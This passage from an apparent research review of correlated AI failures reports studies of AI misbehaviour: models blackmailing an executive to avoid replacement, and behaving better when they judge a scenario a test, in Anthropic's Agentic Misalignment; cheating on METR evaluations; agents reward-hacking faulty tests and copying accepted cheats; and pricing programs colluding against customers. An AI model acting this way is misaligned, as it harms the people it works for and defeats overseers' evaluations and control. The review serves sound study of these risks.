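2. If those models are nearly all alike, they will tend to be all right or all wrong on any given question.
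3. The method then classifies most questions as very easy or very hard.
4. It expects every model to fail a very hard question, so when they all do, it finds nothing left to explain. The measured excess falls to about zero, however many flaws the models share.
5. If the researcher adds models of a different kind, some of them answer the "very hard" questions correctly. Those questions now look only moderately hard, and the failure of the whole original group becomes surprising.

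Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models looked almost uncorrelated when analysed by themselves, but became clearly correlated as the researchers added models from other companies. They also trained 40 "random forests", a simpler kind of prediction program, to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Although the forests came from the same method and the same data, they looked correlated only after the researchers added other types of program to the comparison.

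More elaborate corrections can't by themselves settle whether models share a flaw. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can make any set of results look independent. With three models, for example, a researcher could sort the questions into eight types, one for each possible pattern of right and wrong answers. Every model's result would then be certain within each type, leaving no agreement for a shared flaw to explain. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand, on other grounds, which kinds of agreement to treat as normal.

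The researchers suggest trying several reasonable baselines and checking whether the answers differ. On the Hugging Face data, they allowed models to have two kinds of ability. The models fell into two clusters that lined up with who had built them, but not with overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that some of the monoculture there was real. On HELM, a single scale of ability described the models well, which could mean either that their errors were independent or that the models were too similar to tell.

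The dispute matters less for estimating how often systems will fail together, because the ρ in the variance formula covers coinciding failures whatever their cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. A human reviewer might immediately spot a mistake that models make because of something in their training, but neither a reviewer nor a different model will help much with a case that is hard for anyone. Item response theory can't distinguish these two causes when all the data come from AI models, because a question that every model fails would count as hard even if most people could answer it.

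### What copies of one model have in common

Begin and colleagues ran what they called a prediction market among copies of a small Llama model, using questions about common misconceptions rather than future events. Each copy chose between a true and a false answer and bet play money on its choice. The error correlation between copies was 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and one copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time, a difference too small to mean much. Accuracy was no better with 40 copies than with five.

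Between copies of the same model, ρ largely measures how consistently the model repeats its answers, so a ρ of 0.70 is less surprising than it seems. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would have a ρ of 1 with its own copies, whether it was good or bad at the task.

The errors of copies of a model became more correlated after preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people, or another AI system, liked better. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after this step. In the version with 8 billion parameters, ρ between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and in the version with 70 billion, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. A third comparison, with a model from Princeton University, showed a larger rise of 0.46, but that model was right only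 54% of the time before preference training, so its errors may have looked independent because it was nearly guessing.

These rises of 0.24 and 0.28 are better evidence than the 0.70, because both versions of each model answered the same questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the change. But the test was narrow. Most of the models were small, each trial used 50 questions with two possible answers, and the test's designers chose questions that people often get wrong.

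The experiment compared copies, so it also doesn't establish that preference training makes different companies' models more alike. Goel and colleagues report weak evidence that later training in general might. On their similarity scale, the basic versions of Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, two small models from different developers, scored 0.04, while the versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.17. The researchers suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data.

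### Do AI forecasting errors spread to people?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed this. By the N_eff formula, asking all three models is about as informative as asking 1.2 independent forecasters.

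The 0.77 correlation also lacks a suitable baseline. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 by this measure, because their errors would be identical. Spiro compares the models with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those figures come from other research on different questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias.

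A shared bias would do more damage if people absorbed it. Spiro tested whether they had, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between the start of that month and February 2023, the Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' forecasts. But the crowd was also moving towards the truth, as the models often were. After Spiro allowed for this, each 10-point gap between a model's forecast and the crowd's was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points towards the model, which could easily have been due to chance.

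This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Its models were also newer than any the forecasters could have consulted in early 2023, so it could detect influence only if the older models had similar biases. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters. Their average squared error was about half that of the best model, so they had little reason to copy one. An office worker with no record of past forecasts might behave differently.

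Spiro also found signs of influence in the other direction, from people to models. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's bias varied across five topics in much the same way as the models' bias, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both overestimated by 25 points. The models may therefore have learned these errors from people's writing. The resemblance disappeared after the release, but one topic had only six questions left by then, and the change was not statistically significant. If the models did inherit human errors, a person who asks one for a second opinion may get the same mistake back, stated with more confidence.

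### When there is no wrong answer

Models can also resemble one another on tasks with no wrong answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They measured similarity with software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

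As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any answers on the same subject would score higher than that. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a setting intended to increase variety. That share is two to three times the new baseline, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* says that the unrelated answers only illustrate the scale.

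The original study's most memorable example was a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 2,150 of those answers by content and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in 3%, which disproves the two groups but makes the answers look even more uniform. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but nobody has measured how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

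In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) did compare models with people, although they measured what people like to read rather than what they would write. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers reflecting different values. Someone grieving, for example, might want religious comfort or a secular reminder that healing takes time. Choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

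Uniform answers like these could narrow what people read without any system failing, so they bear more on Christiano's and Kulveit's worries about culture than on a sudden joint failure. They also seem easier to change than shared errors. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model for four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The models could evidently write other answers but didn't by default. This method also worked better than collecting answers from all 21 models for teaching AI systems about people's differing preferences. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by rewording the request, such as by telling the model it was a poet who avoided clichés. The most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

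### Making models fail separately

Begin and colleagues tested the obvious remedy for shared errors, using different models, along with several cheaper options. Each reduced ρ without bringing it close to zero.

| Ten AI forecasters | Error correlation (ρ) | N_eff |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, with little randomness in their answers | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| The same, with moderate randomness | 0.54 | 1.7 |
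| The same, with high randomness | 0.21 | 3.4 |
| Copies of one model, each told to play a different role | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 |

High randomness is a poor choice despite having the best result in the table, because accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. The errors overlapped less partly because there were more careless ones. Giving each copy a role, such as sceptic or subject expert, did not reduce accuracy and worked nearly as well as mixing families. With ρ at 0.40, even an unlimited number of models from different families would be equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent forecasters. Adding a second supplier is therefore worthwhile, though the gain from each further one shrinks and is very small by the tenth.

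A proof by Cohen and colleagues helps explain why variety among models is hard to achieve. When lenders train on the same data, no training method can fully make up for people missing from it. Only more independent data reliably reduces the risk from those gaps.

Training again on the same data is the remedy for errors that come from random choices in training. It works well if the outcome depends mainly on those choices and hardly at all on which people were in the data. Suppose a method wrongly rejects a certain applicant 10% of the time, and a new sample of people would change its decision about her only 1% of the time if the random choices stayed the same. If five lenders each train separately on the same sample, the paper's theorem guarantees that, for at least nine samples in ten, the probability that all five reject her is no more than about one in 400. However, methods this stable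 need a great deal of data. Unless there are very many lenders, giving each one separate data usually takes less data in total.

Splitting a fixed amount of data evenly between two models can also help. Each will be less accurate than one model trained on all the data, but both may fail on the same case less often than the single model fails. A bank that wanted a second opinion on its rejections might reasonably prefer the two models.

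The paper also considers lenders that adapt the same pretrained model, as many organisations now do. Suppose pretraining is equally likely to turn out well or badly for a certain kind of applicant. Each lender wrongly rejects such applicants 1% of the time if it went well and 19% if it went badly, which averages 10%. If five lenders share a pretrained model and do everything else separately, all five wrongly reject the same applicant about once in 8,000 cases, compared with once in 100,000 if their models were pretrained independently. Each lender's own error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference by testing its own system.

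These proofs cover yes-or-no decisions in which each case has a fixed right answer. Nobody has yet extended them to systems that write text or carry out long tasks.

### From shared test errors to failures in use

A benchmark gives every model the same question in nearly the same words. Two banks that use the same model would write different instructions for it, connect it to different records and have different staff check the results. These differences could make their errors overlap less than they do on a benchmark. But systems in use can also fail for reasons that no benchmark covers. Two models with different weaknesses will still fail at the same time if the data centre they share loses power.

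Test results also don't show when shared errors would occur. Two hospitals' systems might misread the same rare type of scan, but the hospitals could receive such scans years apart. The results can't distinguish this from a fault that appears everywhere on the same day. The tests also don't give more weight to more important questions, so a model's mistakes about astronomy count as much towards ρ as its mistakes about drug doses.

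How many organisations use each model is also unknown. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms chose evenly among 20 models. If most real firms used the same model, most shared errors would come from identical systems, and the similarity between different models would hardly matter. The newest models in the simulation date from 2024. The link between accuracy and shared errors suggests that current models share more of their errors, but they also make fewer errors, and these studies can't show which change has had the larger effect on joint failures.

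Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards could track shared errors continuously with little extra work, since they already hold every model's answers. Buyers could then at least see when two products were nearly the same. Measuring joint failure itself would require several employers' decisions about the same applicants and some evidence of which applicants could have done the job.

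## Experiments on single models and on groups of agents

Experiments can test more directly than benchmarks whether a model can carry out a long plan and how it behaves once it sees what other agents are doing. Benchmarks can't show either, because they record answers to separate questions. In experiments, researchers give a model a long job or a chance to misbehave, or put it to work alongside other agents.

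### How long a job can one model finish?

The single-agent model depends on a system that can complete many steps without a fatal mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability with a 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

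Horizons have grown faster than some well-informed people expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. If that continued, the best model of late 2027 would succeed at ten-week projects half the time.

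The trend is much more certain than any one figure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are almost as easy for AI systems as two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, and recent doublings probably represent more progress than some of the early ones did.

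Cheating has made the newest models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. R&D World reports that Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it left them out. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It isn't obvious which estimate to use when assessing the risk of a takeover. An agent trying to seize power would not follow the rules either, but passing a test by cheating doesn't show that the model could have done the work.

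METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, and a program can usually check the result. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although models had improved within a year from clearly below the required standard to borderline. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

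Someone planning a takeover would need this kind of judgment. A program can check whether an attempt to hack a computer worked, but not whether a general is starting to waver. The single-agent model's assumption about capability therefore looks stronger for hacking and software work than for politics.

### Will a model turn on its owner?

In the single-agent model, a capable system is dangerous only if it also pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known test of what a model does when its goals conflict with its employer's wishes. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. When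 the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, nearly all the models behaved harmlessly.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account, in which models from every major developer tested showed at least some willingness to do harm. This included leaking company secrets and, in extreme scenarios, taking actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic attributed this behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use.

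The scenario made blackmail very easy to think of. Real inboxes seldom contain both a threat and the means of defeating it, and a model trained on fiction may recognise the plot. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This difference could arise because the model behaves well when it suspects someone is watching, or because its statements and its choice of action both depended on how seriously it was taking the story.

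In this experiment, the researchers wrote the goals into the models' instructions, and sending a threatening email takes a single step. The results therefore support the idea that a model will use harmful means to protect a goal it was given, but they provide little evidence about whether training leaves models with unintended goals of their own that last for weeks. Anthropic mentions the possibility of slower, preventive action against a person who is not yet a threat, but its blackmail scenario did not test for this. The models also date from the first half of 2025, when the longest time horizons METR had measured were a few hours.

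### Do errors add up to a goal?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out whether a model's mistakes point consistently in one direction. Suppose a grower asks two AI systems, many times over, to set a greenhouse to 20 degrees. One always sets it to 23. The other sets it to 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Both are always three degrees out, so both have an average squared error of 9. But the errors of the system that always chooses 23 are all bias, while the other system is right on average and its errors are all variance:

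Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence is 0 for the system that always chooses 23, and 1 for the system that wavers. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula that works on probabilities. Other versions gave similar results.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and attitudes related to AI safety. In every test, errors became less coherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a stable goal of staying in operation.

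Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was considerably less consistent than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate, so difficulty can't be the only cause of the inconsistency.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' errors on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. They take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

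If this pattern holds for much more capable systems, it favours the many-systems model. Taking power would require a long series of actions toward the same end, and an agent that made random mistakes would keep undoing its own plan. Random mistakes can still ruin individual jobs, and more jobs are ruined as more systems are put to work. Hägele and colleagues expect such failures to resemble industrial accidents.

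But incoherence also counts against the more dramatic versions of the many-systems model. If a model's errors are purely random, the correlation ρ between its copies' errors is 0, so the errors add to the total harm from AI mistakes without making a thousand hospitals fail on the same day. Simultaneous failures like that require errors that are consistent or caused by something outside the models.

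The trend is easy to overinterpret, partly because incoherence is variance as a share of total error (bias² plus variance), so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 30 to 5 and variance from 10 to 5, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though the model makes fewer consistent mistakes and fewer random ones.

Giving a consistently wrong answer to a chemistry question is also very different from having a goal. An embezzler who used a different trick every month would have a consistent aim, but would look incoherent to someone who compared only the tricks. The researchers could not look for hidden aims like this because they needed tasks with a known right answer. They also chose tasks where they saw no serious fault in what training had rewarded. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias would dominate as models improve,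 because better training would remove the other errors and leave that one. This is close to Christiano's worry about goals that are easy to measure.

Randomness may also be fairly easy to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent usually can't repeat an action in the world, such as sending an email. But it could draft the email 32 times before sending one. Time horizons have grown from hours to a working week since these models came out, so models have evidently become more reliable, at least on tasks with checkable results.

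### Cheating that spreads

METR found cheating in a model working by itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School on whether agents also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid registered each design and its predictions in advance. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The rules forbade writing code to suit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated by writing a program that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

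When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could look up the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone but read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 who worked in a team without it. The first cheating therefore came more from the wording of the instructions than from being in a group.

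Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid's preferred explanation is that acceptance acts as permission. Agents often cited acceptance in their written reasoning, and relabelling the same cheat changed how many agents copied it. But the record also gave agents working code for a test that no honest program could pass. One comparison suggests that this practical help mattered a great deal, because most agents copied the cheat even when it wasn't attributed to a teammate. All 84 agents copied it when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when the record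 presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

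Cheating probably began in many places at once, as agents noticed that honest work was failing, and then spread from there. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents in its network that were free to choose, so it can't account for the 11% who cheated in the next round. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record.

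Cheating also depended heavily on the task. None of the 3,055 submissions for the second problem used in the networks involved cheating. The spread number R must have been high on the first problem and close to zero on the second, even though the model and rules were the same.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. After three rounds, the cheating rate in the networks was 12% with messages naming the faulty test and 30% without them. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. A company that runs teams of agents could therefore benefit a lot from marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

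The cheating partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

Vaid reports 20,111 agents, but this total counts each agent once for every round it worked, and about four-fifths of it came from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem that an agent could not pass honestly, so the temptation to cheat was unusually strong. The results are good evidence that cheating can spread through shared work, but a poor guide to how often it does so in ordinary offices.

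### Agreement that nobody asked for

Groups can also settle on a shared choice when there is no rule to break. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a short list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Whole groups came to use the same name, even though each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and did not know it belonged to a larger group.

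Because agents earned points for matching, some convention was almost certain to emerge. It was more surprising that groups tended to favour particular names even when agents had shown no preference in their first encounter, before they had any memories. The bias came from how agents reacted to experience. Suppose an agent starts with M or Q equally often. If a failed match with M makes it switch to Q 60% of the time, but a failed match with Q makes it switch to M only 50% of the time, then Q will gradually gain ground, even though a test of the agent's first choice would show no bias.

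The researchers found the same effect when they changed the prompts and the names, and in models without the usual fine-tuning. But choosing between letters is a harmless task, and the experiment doesn't show that groups drift in the same way on questions where they have evidence about the right answer.

Agents may converge even without a reward. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes experiments by Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues on ten Claude, GPT and Llama models. The researchers assigned each agent one of two meaningless options. Then, one at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt contained no instruction to agree.

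Most models tended to pick the more popular option. How strongly they did so, which the researchers call the majority force, followed the same equation as a long-established model of magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with one another. In the simplest version of that model, the chance of choosing option A is:

½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here β is the majority force, m is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose 60% of agents have chosen A, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses A 55% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink. If β is 2, it chooses A 69% of the time, and the majority tends to grow until about 98% agree. A fairly small difference in how individual agents respond to the group can determine whether the group ends up divided or nearly unanimous.

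Agreement became extremely unlikely once a group exceeded a certain size, which was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and perhaps 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the experiment. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, so replacing weak agents with stronger ones may make a group more uniform. Kim and colleagues similarly found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes on benchmarks.

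De Marzo told Öz that individually well-aligned agents could settle into a harmful shared state through conformity alone. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because the agents' choice had no right answer and nothing at stake. A person might well copy everyone else when choosing between two meaningless symbols, but refuse to do so when it would be dangerous.

### Falsehoods and prices

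Agents that pass work along a chain can do harm without any pressure to conform. Hammond and colleagues include a case study on how falsehoods can spread as text passes from one language model to the next. If each model keeps 98% of the facts it receives, 82% remain after ten rewrites and 36% after fifty. Each rewrite would still look almost perfect to someone who compared it only with the text it came from. Such a chain is artificial, because a journalist or a well-designed agent can go back to the original, and doing so once would remove most of the accumulated error.

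In markets, the danger is that programs learn to cooperate against their customers. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two identical firms whose programs set prices by trial and error. Each program could see only the market prices and its own profits. They could reach high, collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, they had also learned to punish a rival's price cut harshly enough to make a one-round cut unprofitable.

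How worrying this is depends partly on how often prices change. At one change a day, 50,000 rounds would take 137 years, but at one a minute, about five weeks. Frick's market was also very orderly, with two firms, constant costs and no random changes in demand. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of earlier research, notes that some results of this kind did not hold when noise was added. It also suggests that better learners might collude less, because a program that experiments more keeps disrupting the collusion.

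Financial markets are noisier, but that may not prevent collusion. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which trading programs had private information about an asset's value. Trading aggressively on such information moves the price and reduces the profit for everyone who has it. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating or agreeing to do so.

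They did this in two ways. When there was little noise, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading, as Frick's did with price cuts. When there was more noise, they all learned the same mistake: after losing money on an aggressive trade through bad luck, a program avoided trying it again, so every program became too cautious. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity". It is one of the clearest examples of coinciding errors having the same effect as coordination, and a regulator would find no signs of a deal.

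The result depends on the trading programs learning in similar ways, and these programs were much simpler than the language models in the other experiments. A firm using a different learning method might notice that its rivals were too cautious and take their profits.

### Does good behaviour alone predict good behaviour in a group?

Vaid's experiments allow the most direct comparison, because the same models faced the same kind of problem with different numbers of accepted cheats in view:

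| OpenAI model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 cheated far more often than Terra after a single accepted cheat, although a buyer who looked only at the column for no accepted cheats would choose GPT-4.1. A model's behaviour without bad examples was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour with them.

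Some models behave well in both conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A good result for one model on one kind of task may therefore not extend to other models or tasks.

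Testers can still learn about these problems without building a society of agents. In many of Vaid's experiments, one agent read a record that Vaid had prepared instead of working in a live team, and that was enough to reveal the problem. De Marzo and colleagues could estimate how a large group would behave from the way individual agents responded to different majorities. The naming bias would also show up in a single agent if the tester gave it a variety of past encounters. All of these tests give the agent something to react to, which the usual test of a model by itself leaves out.

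Tests with prepared material will miss behaviour that develops only as agents respond to one another over time. Frick's programs learned through competition when to punish a price cut, so a regulator who examined either program before it had competed would have found no collusive strategy.

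## The record of fraud, spam and mass-produced content

Cheap AI systems are well suited to fraud because fraudsters lose little when an attempt fails. Fraud is probably the largest harm people already cause with these systems, although nobody knows how much of it depends on AI.

### Why cheaper conversations create new victims

A fraudster's expected profit from each target is:

Profit = success rate × payout − cost

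Suppose a gang pays someone $4 for an hour of chatting with each target, and one target in 200 sends the gang $500. The average target brings in $2.50, so the gang loses $1.50 on each and has to find people who are more likely to pay. If a chatbot that is no more persuasive can hold the same conversation for 10 cents, the gang makes $2.40 per target. Across a million targets, a loss of $1.5 million becomes a profit of $2.4 million.

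At $4 a conversation, the gang breaks even if one target in 125 pays, but at 10 cents it needs only one in 5,000. People who were too sceptical or too poor to be worth an hour's wages become worth approaching. The gang may steal more even as its success rate falls, so a campaign that nearly everybody ignores can still be profitable.

Cheap conversation may also change what a scam looks like. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that an absurd first email can be good business, because it puts off sceptics who would waste the fraudster's time and then refuse to pay. A gang whose chatbot can talk to sceptics for almost nothing has less reason to put them off, and can send everyone a plausible message. That is bad news for the 27% of adults who, according to GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2025), look for spelling and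 grammar mistakes when deciding whether an offer is genuine. (GASA is the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit group.)

### Who does what in a large fraud

Large frauds often involve several groups that supply each other with goods and services. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes sellers in Eastern Europe who supply gangs running scam centres in Southeast Asia with phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for imitating a trusted website. The gangs pay networks in South Asia to launder the money.

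Tools for fraud are already cheap. Asia Times reports that Lighthouse, a Chinese-language seller of phishing kits, took in about $1.5 million in three years, while a campaign of fake road-toll messages took in $1 billion. Even if the campaign's operators had been Lighthouse's only customers, they would have spent about 0.15% of their takings on its kits, so cheaper kits would hardly change the profits of a fraud on that scale.

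Romance and investment scams take a lot of labor because somebody has to talk with the victim for weeks, in the victim's language, to gain their trust. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that this used to limit how many victims a gang could pursue at once, and that AI has removed the limit. Gangs can use AI to write scripts, invent profiles, imitate faces and voices, and hold some of the conversations.

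But scams still involve many people. UNICRI (2026), a United Nations crime research institute, links at least 300,000 people to scam compounds, and INTERPOL says that gangs have trafficked people of nearly 80 nationalities into such centres. Burns Koven (2026) said in written testimony that money flowing into one kind of long-running investment scam has dropped noticeably during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday since about 2022. Chatbots could have worked through the holiday, so either people still do much of the work or the chatbots still need people to supervise them. Forced labour may also cost the gangs so little that they are in no hurry to replace it.

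Launderers handle the last stage. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language networks processed $16.1 billion of the more than $82 billion in illicit cryptocurrency laundered in 2025. Online marketplaces connect launderers with gangs and tool sellers, hold payments until both sides have delivered, and publish customer reviews. After American authorities cut off Huione, the best-known marketplace, from the US financial system, its sellers advertised elsewhere with little interruption. This is close to what Critch meant by a process that continues regardless of who performs each step.

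INTERPOL also warns that AI agents can now plan and carry out a whole fraud campaign by themselves. However, its example is an extortion attack, in which an agent breaks into computers, selects valuable data and calculates a ransom. This doesn't show that agents can run a months-long romance scam, from sending the first message to laundering the money.

### What the FBI's AI label measures

People filed 1,008,597 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893,346,472 (4.3% of the total).

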